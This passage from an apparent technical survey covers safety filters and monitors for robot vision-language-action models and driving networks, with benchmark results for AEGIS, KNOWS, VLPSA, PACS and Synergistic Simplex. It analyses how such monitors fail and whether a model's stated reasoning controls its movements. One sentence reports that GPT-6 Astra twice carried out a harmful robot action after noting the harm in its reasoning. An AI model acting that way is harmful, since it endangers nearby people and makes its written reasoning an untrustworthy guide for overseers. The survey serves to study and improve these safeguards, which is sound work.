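| Safe Wipe: wipe a table around forbidden objects | 62% → 6% of the dirt removed | Collisions: 84% → 72% | 13% |
| Stack three blocks in a set order | 0% → 52% | Correct order: 0% → 80% | 32% |
| Stack four blocks in a set order | 0% → 0% | Correct order: 0% → 64% | 69% |

The filter did best at stacking three blocks, where the unfiltered controller always reached for the wrong block first. On Safe Wipe it stopped nearly all the useful work and still let the arm hit a forbidden object in 36 of 50 scenes, compared with 42 without it. Even with the objects' exact positions from the simulator, the filter left collisions at 46% on Safe Grab and 48% on Safe Wipe, so seeing the objects was only part of the difficulty. Tabbara and colleagues found that it sometimes steered the arm away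 from one obstacle and into another. With images alone, it also sometimes failed to distinguish an arm touching an object from one in front of it.

In a separate Safe Grab test, with one forbidden and one permitted object, the arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of scenes. With objects the filter had not been trained on, the rate doubled to 52%.

The search for a close alternative takes about 220 milliseconds per step, but the controller allows only 50, so the simulation paused until each search finished. Running the fallback policy's action directly takes 43 milliseconds. On both tasks with camera images, this gave collision rates similar to those with the search, but it reduced success at stacking three blocks from 52% to 33%.

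Training also requires a way to detect when the robot has broken a rule. The researchers tested whether vision-language models could do this from images, but the best of eleven, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized only 56% of failures. They used distances from the simulator instead. Because the filter uses π0.5's own activations, it would not be an independent monitor for π0.5.

### Detecting danger and choosing a safe action

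A verifier that resamples must detect a dangerous action chunk and also find a safer one. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured these abilities separately in simulation.

As a best case, Bolla used the simulator itself as the world model. Before each movement, the filter copied the exact state of the simulated scene and ran the VLA's chunk in the copy. A chunk was unsafe if, for example, it moved an unrelated object by more than 5 millimetres or pressed on something with more than 200 newtons. The filter then tried 15 other samples from the VLA and chose the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 were unsafe, it also tried two short fallback movements, one straight up and one up and away from the nearest unrelated object.

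With exact prediction, the share of runs without a violation rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of VLA and benchmark. For π0.5 on the LIBERO-10 tasks, that share rose from 70.5% to 94%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%.

Bolla then trained six critics to predict violations, using the simulator's labels for all 16 samples at each of 46,202 decisions. Five received the proposed chunk as input. Across all decisions, they separated safe from unsafe chunks with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86. The sixth critic received only the current state and also scored 0.86. When Bolla compared only the 16 samples from the same decision, the five critics scored between 0.55 and 0.56, barely better than guessing.

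For example, suppose 1 of 16 samples is unsafe when the gripper is far from a glass, and 12 of 16 are unsafe when it is right beside the glass. Suppose also that a critic gives every sample in the first situation the same low danger score and every sample in the second the same high one. Its AUROC over all 32 samples is 0.86. But because the 16 samples beside the glass have the same score, the choice among them is random and is safe only a quarter of the time.

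Models that predict the future explicitly did no better. Cosmos Policy, which generates video of the expected result, had a median error of 6.5 millimetres when predicting where disturbed objects would end up. Assuming nothing moved gave a smaller error of 5.8 millimetres. Both errors exceeded the 5-millimetre limit for a violation.

Even an exact simulator needs accurate starting positions. When Bolla shifted the objects by a median of 2.35 millimetres on LIBERO-Spatial, another set of tasks, the filter still detected unsafe chunks well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But when at least one sample was safe, it picked a safe one 61% of the time, down from 100%. Two samples from the same VLA may differ by only a few millimetres, so a small position error can change which one the filter ranks as safer, even if the filter still detects that the gripper is dangerously close to something.

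In 43% of the decisions on LIBERO-Spatial where π0.5's first chunk was unsafe, all 64 samples were unsafe. Bolla also tried the two fallback movements as soon as the first chunk failed, without considering other samples. This came within 0.8 points of the full filter's safety rate on LIBERO-Spatial and within 3.5 points on LIBERO-10, but it lowered success on LIBERO-10 by 7 points, compared with 5 for the full filter. For π0.5, then, having a good fallback mattered more than choosing among samples. This test still used the exact simulator to compare the fallbacks with the chunk, so a learned verifier might do worse.

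The exact filter is also too slow for a real robot. It takes 5 to 8 seconds when the first chunk is unsafe, but the robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second.

Bolla's result does not rule out learned verifiers in general. Only 1,641 of the training decisions included both safe and unsafe samples, so the critics had few chances to learn the difference, and all the data came from one VLA. *Pre-VLA* gives some evidence that learned scores can distinguish between chunks, because resampling raised task success. If the scores reflected only the situation, the resampled chunks would have been no better on average than the VLA's first attempt, so the scores must contain some information about which chunk is better for completing the task. Whether they also indicate which chunk is safer is unknown.

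### When the world model is wrong

All the learned verifiers in this section can make mistakes in situations that were rare or absent in training. Some of these mistakes only make the robot more cautious. For example, when Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model for a simulated car on data with no right turns, the filter classified failure as unavoidable wherever only a right turn could prevent it.

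The opposite mistake, predicting that an unsafe action is safe, is more dangerous. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on recordings in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden zone. When they had the model predict the result of driving into the zone, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would approve the drive.

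Their remedy, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several networks learn from the same data, but with different starting parameters, to predict the next latent state. They tend to agree where the data are plentiful and to disagree where they had to guess. If $u$ is their disagreement about the latest step and $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable level, the margin becomes

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

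where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The recursion then works as before, so the filter also steers away from states that would force the robot into unfamiliar territory later. Conformal prediction sets $\epsilon$ from held-out recordings.

Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions. Without a filter, the arm succeeded in 58% of runs and failed in 41%. It succeeded in 68% and failed in 30% with the plain latent filter, and succeeded in 72% and failed in 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the plain filter, and the share of runs that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 1% without a filter to 8% with UNISafe. The arm still failed in 28% of runs with a filter trained only on successful runs, which has to treat every failure as unfamiliar, so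 using uncertainty did not replace training on examples of actual failures.

In a Jenga test, a real arm replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the plain filter did.

As with SAFE, the conformal guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers. The networks share their training data, so they can all make the same wrong prediction, and Seo and colleagues note that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar situations. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. A hand that suddenly reaches across the table violates the second assumption. Even if UNISafe then detects that the scene is unfamiliar, its fallback policy was learned from the same world model and may have no reliable way to return the robot to safety.

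## Correcting commands before they reach the motors

The learned filters in the previous section evaluate an action using a world model's predictions. If a sensor can measure where the obstacles are, a safety filter can use geometry instead. Such a filter usually uses a control barrier function to calculate how fast the gripper may approach an obstacle, and changes the VLA's command only if the command exceeds that speed.

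### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

Suppose the gripper is moving straight towards a person's hand that is resting on the table. If $d$ is the distance between them and $d_{\min}$ is the required clearance, the barrier function is the margin that remains:

$$h = d - d_{\min}$$

The filter requires the approach speed $v$ to satisfy

$$v \le g\,h$$

where $g$ is a constant that the engineers choose. With a distance of 0.30 metres, a clearance of 0.10 metres and $g = 2$ per second, the margin is 0.20 metres and the limit is 0.4 metres per second. If the VLA commands 0.5 metres per second, the filter cuts it to 0.4. Once the gripper is 15 centimetres from the hand, the margin is 0.05 metres and the limit is 0.1 metres per second.

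The margin shrinks at the approach speed, so the rule is the same as $\dot h \ge -g h$, which gives

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-gt}$$

The right-hand side is always positive, so the gripper never enters the clearance zone. Even if it always moves at the limit, it still has 2.7 centimetres of margin after one second. A real controller updates in steps, but the gripper still stays out of the zone if no step can use up the whole margin. At 15 commands per second, each step uses at most 13% of the remaining margin.

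A larger $g$ lets the robot work at full speed closer to people, but it makes the robot less tolerant of delays. With $g = 10$, a gripper 2 centimetres outside the clearance zone may still move at 0.2 metres per second. If the arm takes a tenth of a second to respond to a slower command, the gripper covers those 2 centimetres before it slows down. With $g = 2$, it would cover 4 millimetres in that time.

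The filter can only use the measured distance. If the camera overestimates the distance by 5 centimetres, the filter lets the gripper come within 5 centimetres of the hand, half the required 10-centimetre clearance, without detecting a violation. With an error of 10 centimetres, the gripper touches the hand. Engineers can add the largest error they expect to the clearance, but the robot then has to keep further away from everything.

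### From a speed limit to a filter

A gripper rarely moves straight at an obstacle, so the general filter has to handle movement in any direction. For each command, it solves a small optimization problem called a quadratic program:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -g\,h(x)$$

Here $u_{\text{VLA}}$ is the VLA's command and $x$ describes the positions of the robot and the obstacle. The filter picks the command closest to the VLA's among those that satisfy the speed rule. If the VLA's command already satisfies the rule, the filter leaves it unchanged. Each additional obstacle adds one constraint.

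With a single stationary obstacle, the solution is simple enough to write down. If $n$ is a vector of length 1 that points from the gripper to the obstacle, then

$$u_{\text{safe}} = u_{\text{VLA}} - \max(0,\; n \cdot u_{\text{VLA}} - g h)\, n$$

The filter removes the excess speed towards the obstacle and leaves the rest of the movement unchanged. Suppose $g = 2$, the margin is 0.05 metres, and the VLA commands 0.5 metres per second towards the hand and 0.3 sideways. The robot then moves at 0.1 towards the hand and 0.3 sideways, so its path bends around the hand. If the command has no sideways part, the gripper slows to a stop at the edge of the clearance zone. The person is safe, but the robot never reaches the cup, even though the VLA keeps commanding it forwards.

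### How AEGIS finds the obstacle

The filter needs the position and shape of the obstacle, which a VLA does not output. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, present AEGIS, which they describe as the first system to combine control barrier functions with VLAs. It obtains the shape in four steps:

1. A vision-language model receives a camera image and the instruction, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
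2. An object detector finds that object in the image and draws a box around it.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the pixels in the box into points in space. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest cluster of the rest.
4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, stands for the gripper.

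The barrier function is the gap between the two ellipsoids. Correcting a command takes 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the control cycle.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with household objects as obstacles. It has 16 tasks, each with an obstacle near the target or directly in the robot's path, and 1,600 runs in total. With the full range of movements, π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs without the filter and 68.9% with it. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%. One reason is that an unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object the arm was supposed to pick up. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

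### What the guarantee covers

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, yet AEGIS had a collision in nearly a third of its runs. The proof assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids completely enclose the real obstacle and gripper, and these assumptions often fail. AEGIS can break the second one itself, because it discards the outermost 20% of points before fitting an ellipsoid, which may leave out the handle of a mug or the tip of a finger. The researchers attribute the collisions mainly to perception errors like these. Some also involved the rest of the arm, which the proof doesn't cover.

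A guarantee for a filter of this kind is therefore conditional. The robot will avoid the obstacle if the sensors perceive it, if the estimated shape is at least as large as the real one, and if the arm moves as the robot model predicts. The proof does not establish how likely these conditions are to hold.

The conditions are easiest to meet when the constraint is known in advance. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) added a related safety layer to Octo, a general-purpose robot policy, and had a real arm play air hockey. The layer had to keep the arm on the table's surface and within its joint limits, without letting it hit the table. It needed an accurate model of the arm but did not have to locate the table in a camera image. The arm stayed within these limits with the layer but violated them heavily without it, even though Octo had been trained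 on safe demonstrations of the game. Avoiding a person's hand beside a cup is much harder, because the hand's position and shape come from sensors and can change at any moment.

### Taking the target from the VLA's attention

AEGIS picks one obstacle and ignores the rest of the scene. KNOWS, the filter from *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), instead identifies the object the arm is reaching for and treats every other object as an obstacle.

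KNOWS identifies the target from the VLA's attention, the mechanism that gives some parts of the network's input more weight than others. The network has many attention units, called heads. Park and colleagues found one in π0.5 whose weights concentrate on the object the arm is approaching. KNOWS adds up the weight on each object over recent frames and divides it by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, the filter doesn't treat it as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats everything as an obstacle.

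Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, because the network already computes most of it. KNOWS also tracks the position of every object at each step. All of this takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 commands per second. The vision-language model in a system like AEGIS is too slow to run at every step, so according to Park and colleagues, such systems typically run it only once, at the start of a task.

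The tracking mattered most when obstacles moved. Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a filter that imitates AEGIS. This filter places a single ellipsoid at the start, based on the simulator's outline of the obstacle, and never updates it. With stationary obstacles, the robot collided in 82% of runs without a filter, 21% with the fixed ellipsoid and 27% with KNOWS, averaged over the four groups of SafeLIBERO tasks. When the obstacle moved during the task, the rates were 76%, 71% and 27%, so the fixed ellipsoid barely reduced collisions. The obstacles moved in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stopped, at a speed the researchers chose so that a good filter could cope.

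KNOWS makes the monitor less independent because its filter uses the VLA's attention to decide what to exempt from protection. If the VLA mistakes a person's hand for the cup, its attention will probably concentrate on the hand, and the filter will then exempt the hand. Treating everything as an obstacle in unclear cases helps when the VLA is uncertain, but it doesn't protect the hand when the VLA misidentifies it with high confidence.

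### Correcting a chunk while the network generates it

A filter that corrects one command at a time reacts only when the gripper is already close to the obstacle. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, correct the whole action chunk while π0.5 is still generating it. Their version of π0.5 refines random noise into a chunk of ten actions in ten steps. After each step, the software does the following:

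1. It adds up the velocities in the unfinished chunk to predict the next ten gripper positions.
2. It checks that each position keeps at least a tenth of the margin of the one before.
3. If a position fails, it calculates the smallest change to the chunk that would fix the problem.
4. It passes the corrected chunk back to the network for the next refinement step.

The software can therefore start a detour several actions before the gripper reaches the obstacle, and the network can adapt the rest of the movement to the correction.

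On SafeLIBERO, this method avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs and completed the task in 81.6%. English and colleagues compare these results with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS, but the test conditions differed. The AEGIS figures match those Hu and colleagues published for a version restricted to movements without rotation. AEGIS also had to find the obstacles with cameras, whereas the new method took their positions from the simulator. The new method seems to have had more time as well, since its runs on one task averaged 484 steps, while Hu and colleagues stopped every run in that group of tasks at 300. The idea is promising, but we can't tell from this comparison how much it improves on correcting finished commands.

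The method also needs access to the network's refinement loop, which a customer who uses a VLA over the internet may not have. The robot executes the chunk after the last correction, so it would still need a faster check during execution to protect a moving person.

### Protecting the whole arm and the object it holds

AEGIS, KNOWS and the method that corrects chunks guard only the gripper against collisions, so the robot's elbow or a long object it is carrying can still hit someone. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole arm and any object in its grip.

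Instead of fitting an ellipsoid to each obstacle, VLPSA divides the workspace into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark which are occupied. It then computes a barrier function for the entire free space by solving Poisson's equation:

$$\nabla^2 h = f, \qquad f < 0, \qquad h = 0 \text{ on every obstacle surface}$$

In two dimensions, the solution looks like a rubber sheet pinned at the obstacles and pushed up from below everywhere else. Its height is zero at the obstacles and positive in the free space between them. This works for obstacles of any shape, including hollow ones that an ellipsoid would fill in.

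Hundreds of points on the arm's surface each add a constraint to the quadratic program. The software thickens every obstacle by the spacing of the points, so nothing can slip between the points. When the gripper closes on an object, the software adds points on a box around that object. Solving the equation on a grid with 1-centimetre cells for the whole workspace takes 92 milliseconds, which is too long to keep up with a moving obstacle. VLPSA therefore uses 3-centimetre cells for most of the space and 1-centimetre cells around the task, which takes about 5 milliseconds.

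Wilkinson and colleagues also reran AEGIS under their own conditions, so the results in this table are comparable. Each row covers 1,600 runs on SafeLIBERO with π0.5.

| Filter | Runs without a collision | Task success | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

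VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, and most of this improvement came from protecting the held object. But it completed fewer tasks, and the share of runs that were both safe and successful was about the same. Some runs failed because the VLA kept trying to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching. The lower collision rate is probably worth the lost tasks for a robot near people, but it may not be for one that only moves plastic bowls.

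AEGIS received the correct name of each obstacle in this test, so its 27% collision rate cannot come from choosing the wrong object. VLPSA still had collisions in 8.8% of runs, even with the simulator's noise-free sensors. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the cameras never saw, objects that slipped in the grip, and a quirk in how the simulator handles contact.

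### Obstacles that move by themselves

The speed rule limits how fast the gap closes, so the obstacle's own movement counts too. Suppose the margin is 0.20 metres and $g = 2$, so the gap may close at 0.4 metres per second. If a person's hand approaches at 0.5 metres per second, the gripper has to back away at 0.1 metres per second. A filter that treats the hand as stationary would let the gripper move forwards at 0.4 metres per second, and the gap would close at 0.9 metres per second at first. The gripper would slow down as the margin shrank, but the hand would keep coming, and the margin would be gone in about 0.3 seconds.

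VLPSA includes the obstacle's movement in its calculation. Wilkinson and colleagues tested it on a real Franka arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. The arm put a banana in a bowl twice in one continuous trial, and the margin stayed positive throughout. This shows that the system can run fast enough on real hardware, but one trial gives little evidence of how often it would fail. The researchers also note that a fast obstacle may require the arm to retreat faster than its motors allow, in which case no filter can prevent contact.

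*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) compares several filters in the same test with moving hazards. Collisions occurred in 65.6% of runs with the unfiltered VLA, 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with the paper's own filter. Counting only recorded contact between the robot and the hazard, the rates were 53.9%, 23.6% and 13.2%. The new filter left task success roughly unchanged, at 61.4% compared with 62.9% without a filter. The robot completed the task safely in 50.4% of runs with the new filter and 44.9% with AEGIS, a difference that was not statistically significant.

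In the paper's own test of AEGIS on the original SafeLIBERO, 30.8% of runs had a collision. Hu and colleagues had reported 31.1%, and Wilkinson and colleagues 27.0%. Since results for the same filter varied by about four points between laboratories, a difference of a few points between filters tested in different papers is little evidence that one prevents more collisions.

### Why a corrected robot loses its way

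In SafeLIBERO, filters often raised task success. Huang and colleagues tested the same kind of filter, modelled on AEGIS, on a real robot with an obstacle on the usual path in every run. They fine-tuned π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 to put a sponge in a basket and to close a drawer. The filter prevented all collisions but could make the task fail. The table shows task success, with 20 runs for each figure.

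| Demonstrations and filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual path, no filter | 30% | 35% | 45% | 70% |
| Usual path, with filter | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied paths, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles, with filter | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

With both models on both tasks, the filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 0% to 100%. For π0.5 on the sponge task, it also cut task success from 30% to 5%.

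This happens because the VLA learned from demonstrations in which the gripper always took much the same path, so it learned to choose actions from camera images along that path. When the filter pushes the gripper ten centimetres to one side, the next image comes from a position that was in no demonstration. The VLA's next action is then unreliable and may take the gripper even further from familiar positions, or straight back towards the obstacle, where the filter has to intervene again. Each correction is small and safe, but together they take the robot out of the training distribution. Hu and colleagues saw this too, when AEGIS lifted the gripper to heights that were rare in the training data and the VLA could not guide it back to the target.

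Huang and colleagues therefore changed the demonstrations. In one version, people showed the robot curved paths and paths shifted to the left or right, with no obstacle present. In another, they guided it over and around obstacles that blocked the way. The number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the improvement came from their variety. Mathematically, let $p_0$ be the distribution of situations in the original demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the one in the new demonstrations and $p_S$ the one the robot meets with the filter on. If a fraction $\beta$ of the demonstrations are new, the distance between the combined training data and the filtered robot's situations satisfies

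$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{mixed}}, p_S) \le (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0, p_S) + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu, p_S)$$

If the old demonstrations are at a distance of 0.8, the new ones at 0.4, and three quarters are new, the combined distance is at most 0.5. This calculation treats $p_S$ as fixed, although retraining the VLA also changes where the robot goes. A smaller distance also doesn't guarantee success, so the experiments are better evidence than the inequality. The varied demonstrations also helped with obstacles of new sizes, types and positions, and across tasks. When π0.5 trained on obstacle-avoiding demonstrations for the sponge and ordinary ones for the drawer, it closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% when it trained on ordinary demonstrations alone.

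The filter was still needed after training on better demonstrations. On the sponge task without the filter, π0.5 was collision-free in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter, both were 100%. Twenty runs are too few to tell whether the two kinds of demonstration differ in effect or to show that the filter would never fail, but they are enough to show that the filter prevented the collisions and the training mainly helped the robot finish its task.

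### Braking along the intended path

A filter can also avoid unfamiliar positions by changing only the robot's speed. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents PACS, a path-consistent filter that slows or stops the arm but keeps it on the path in the action chunk.

PACS first turns the chunk into a smooth, timed trajectory. Up to 1,000 times per second, it checks a manoeuvre in which the arm moves slightly further along this trajectory and then brakes to a stop on the same path. It calculates all the space that the arm could occupy during this manoeuvre and all that the person could reach, assuming a maximum speed and acceleration and allowing for the sensor delay and the largest measurement error. If the two spaces never overlap while the arm is moving, the robot continues. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed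 the check. This is the same principle as in Black-Box Simplex, with braking as the fallback.

The VLA or diffusion policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds. An arm paused halfway to the cup therefore gives the network much the same input as one passing through that position, so the network can continue the motion when the person moves away.

Römer and colleagues compared PACS with a control-barrier filter, using the same diffusion policy, on a real arm that sorted red blocks while a person took green ones from the same table. The robot completed the task in 80% of runs with PACS and 43% with the barrier filter, which often pushed the arm into positions from which the policy could not recover. Without a filter, the robot completed the task in 77% of runs but broke the safety rule in all of them. PACS had no recorded violations in the three real tasks, with 30 runs per policy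 on each task. The barrier filter was an earlier design than AEGIS, so the size of the gap may differ for newer filters.

The guarantee for PACS also depends on the arm following its trajectory within a known error, the sensors measuring the person's position within a known error, and the person moving no faster than the assumed maximum. In the sorting task, "safe" means only that the arm has stopped before any possible contact, so the person can still bump into it. For tasks such as taking a block from someone's hand, PACS instead allows contact below a fixed energy limit.

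Braking does not help when the obstacle does not move. In the sponge test by Huang and colleagues, a path-consistent filter would have stopped the arm in front of the obstacle in every run and kept it there. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work. The arm is better off waiting when a person reaches across to the cup, because the hand will soon be gone, but it has to go around a box that blocks the way. The VLA needs demonstrations that prepare it for that detour.

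## Splitting the model so that its intended path can be checked

Barrier filters and path-consistent braking work on the commands a VLA outputs, and neither needs a plan for the whole movement. A developer can also redesign the controller so that it outputs its intended path, or the objects it has detected, before the robot moves. A monitor can then reject a route to the cup because of where it ends, as in a modular pipeline, although neural networks still do the perception and planning. Such designs are further developed in self-driving cars than in robot arms, so most of the evidence comes from driving.

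### Three ways to expose a plan

The designs differ in whether the readable information lies on the route from sensors to motors or beside it.

| Design | Signal flow | What determines the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks joined by a path | Images and instruction → planning network → path → path follower → motors | The path, if the follower has no other information about the route |
| One jointly trained network with readable intermediate outputs | Sensors → encoder → objects and lanes, alongside unlabelled features → planning layers → trajectory → motors | The objects and lanes, the features, or both |
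| One network with a side output | Sensors → features → action → motors; separately, features → list of objects or statement of intention | The features alone |

With separate networks, the planning network might output twenty gripper positions between the edge of the table and the cup. A gate measures the distance from each position to a person's hand. A follower, which is either a second network or a conventional controller, then moves the arm along the approved path. If the follower also receives camera images, it can adjust when someone moves the cup. But it can also learn to leave the path, so the gate's approval gives less assurance that the arm's actual movement will be safe.

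*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu et al., 2025) calls the jointly trained design "modular end-to-end", as opposed to "monolithic" designs, in which a single model does everything between the sensors and the actuators. In joint training, an error in the final trajectory also changes how the network detects objects. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) describes the driving network UniAD as a turning point because it organizes detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around the final plan.

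A side output is the easiest of these to add. The developer trains a small extra branch that turns the network's features into a list of objects or a sentence about what the robot is doing. The network computes the action without using that branch.

### Does the movement depend on the plan?

A monitor that uses an object list to locate the person's hand relies only on the list being correct, but one that uses a planned path to predict where the arm will go also relies on the arm following that path. Otherwise the monitor may approve a path that stays clear of the hand while the arm takes a different one.

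Watching the robot during normal work is not enough to tell whether the arm follows the plan. The model produces the side output and the action from the same images, so they will usually match even if neither affects the other. Suppose the side output is "passing to the left of the hand" in 100 runs, and the arm passes on the left in 99 of them. Most demonstrations may have gone left, with both outputs reproducing that pattern. In the remaining run, the monitor approves a pass on the left, but the arm moves differently.

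A better test is to change the plan and keep everything else the same. Let $o$ stand for the images and the robot's state, $m$ for the exposed plan and $f$ for the part of the controller that comes after the plan. The developer replaces $m$ with a different plan $m'$ and compares the resulting movements:

$$a = f(o, m), \qquad a' = f(o, m')$$

Suppose the plan passes a box on the left, and the developer substitutes one that passes it on the right. If the arm now goes right, its movement depends on the plan, but if it still goes left, the plan only described the movement without controlling it. The dependence can also be partial, for example if the developer shifts the planned path by 10 centimetres and the arm shifts by 3.

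A flow-matching network's movements vary from run to run, so both runs should start from the same random noise, or the developer should repeat each many times. The substituted plan should be one that the network could plausibly have produced. The test should also include plans that contradict the network's usual behavior, because the network is most likely to ignore its plan when the two conflict. The π0.7 tests with reversed instructions applied the same idea to the instruction instead of the path.

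Changing a side output has no effect on the robot's movement, because by design nothing later in the system uses it.

### Written reasons and actual movements

Some models output their plan or their reasons in words. According to eWeek's *Nvidia Built a Self-Driving Car That Can Explain Why It's Braking*, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said that Alpamayo, the company's VLA for driving, outputs its action, its reason for the action and the trajectory it plans to follow. This isn't evidence that the stated reason determines the trajectory. The model could output a sensible explanation for a trajectory that other factors determined.

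Guan and colleagues list the connection between language and action as an open problem in end-to-end driving. They also point out that earlier surveys paid more attention to whether language helps a model answer questions or explain a scene than to whether it improves driving.

In Grover's robot-arm trials, GPT-6 Astra twice completed a harmful action after mentioning the harm in its reasoning or notes. This is a little direct evidence that written reasoning and movement can diverge. But Grover did not edit the reasoning to see whether the movement changed, so the trials do not measure how much the movement depends on the reasoning.

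A monitor can still use written reasons, but only as grounds for more caution. It has good reason to stop the robot if the model writes "moving the knife past the person's hand," but it should still check the distance if the model writes "keeping clear of the hand." If the model also outputs a trajectory, as Huang claims Alpamayo does, the monitor can check that trajectory without relying on the explanation.

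### A monitor that borrows the network's lanes

A monitor usually doesn't rely on the network it monitors, which can make it too cautious. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out when a monitor may safely use some of the network's outputs.

Their starting point is an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which the monitor has its own obstacle detector. The detector is a conventional program that groups lidar measurements into objects. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle's height $y$ satisfies

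$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program. Suppose $k$ is 0.01 and $b$ is 0.2 metres. The detector then finds every obstacle at least half a metre tall within 30 metres. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 68 kilometres per hour, ignoring delays, so this would be its highest safe speed.

If the driving network misses an obstacle, the monitor brakes to a full stop. But the monitor has no information about lanes, so it may also stop for a car parked beside the road. Synergistic Simplex gives the monitor the lane boundaries that the driving network detects. The monitor then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores obstacles elsewhere.

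According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards prohibit a safety program from using unverified outputs like these. They argue that an exception is justified if the output is independent of the function that the monitor protects, which here is obstacle detection. Lane detection qualifies if it neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it. An earlier processing step that feeds into obstacle detection doesn't qualify, because a fault there could make both the network and the monitor miss the same obstacle. The proof also leaves out anything computed from the detected obstacles, such as the planned path, so it doesn't cover a monitor that uses the network's own path to decide which obstacles matter.

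Bansal and colleagues prove that the monitor still protects the car when obstacle detection fails and lane detection is correct. They also calculate the risk when both fail. Let $f_1$ be the probability that the lane error causes an unsafe action by itself, $f_2$ the probability that the missed obstacle would cause one without a monitor, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane error misleads the monitor. The probability of an unsafe action is then

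$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

The researchers call this risk marginally higher than with Perception Simplex, where it is $f_1$. The increase depends on $f_3$. If $f_1$ is 0.1, $f_2$ is 0.9 and $f_3$ is 0.01, the risk rises from 10% to about 11%. If $f_3$ is 0.5, it rises to about 50%, compared with 91% without any monitor. A lane error that places an obstacle from the car's own lane in the next one is likely to mislead the monitor, so an $f_3$ of 0.5 may be realistic for such errors.

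Both errors may also have a common cause. A jointly trained network often computes lanes and obstacles from the same features, so a fault in those features could hide an obstacle and shift a lane boundary at the same time, even though neither output feeds into the other. The lane output would still count as independent under the researchers' definition. The proof is sound, but its guarantee would not apply in this case because it assumes that the lanes are correct.

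The experiments used TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving network, in the CARLA driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. There were ten runs per condition:

| Situation | Network alone | Perception Simplex | With the network's lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
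| Obstacle near the car's lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle near the car's lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

The lane information therefore prevented most of the needless stops. The test does not show how often TransFuser++ misses obstacles, because the researchers created every miss. The obstacles were also stationary, and the analysis assumes working sensors and correct lane information. The guarantee also covers obstacles moving away from the car, but not a pedestrian crossing in front of it.

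In the full design, the monitor also sends the positions of missed obstacles back to the driving software and requests a new plan. It brakes only if the new plan also fails the check. TransFuser++ has no input for these positions, so the researchers tested this part separately, with a planner in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 routes past an obstacle in its lane. The lack of an input also limits the test of altered plans, because a developer can read the lanes and objects that TransFuser++ outputs but may have no simple way to replace them.

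### A guard that reads the scene from the network

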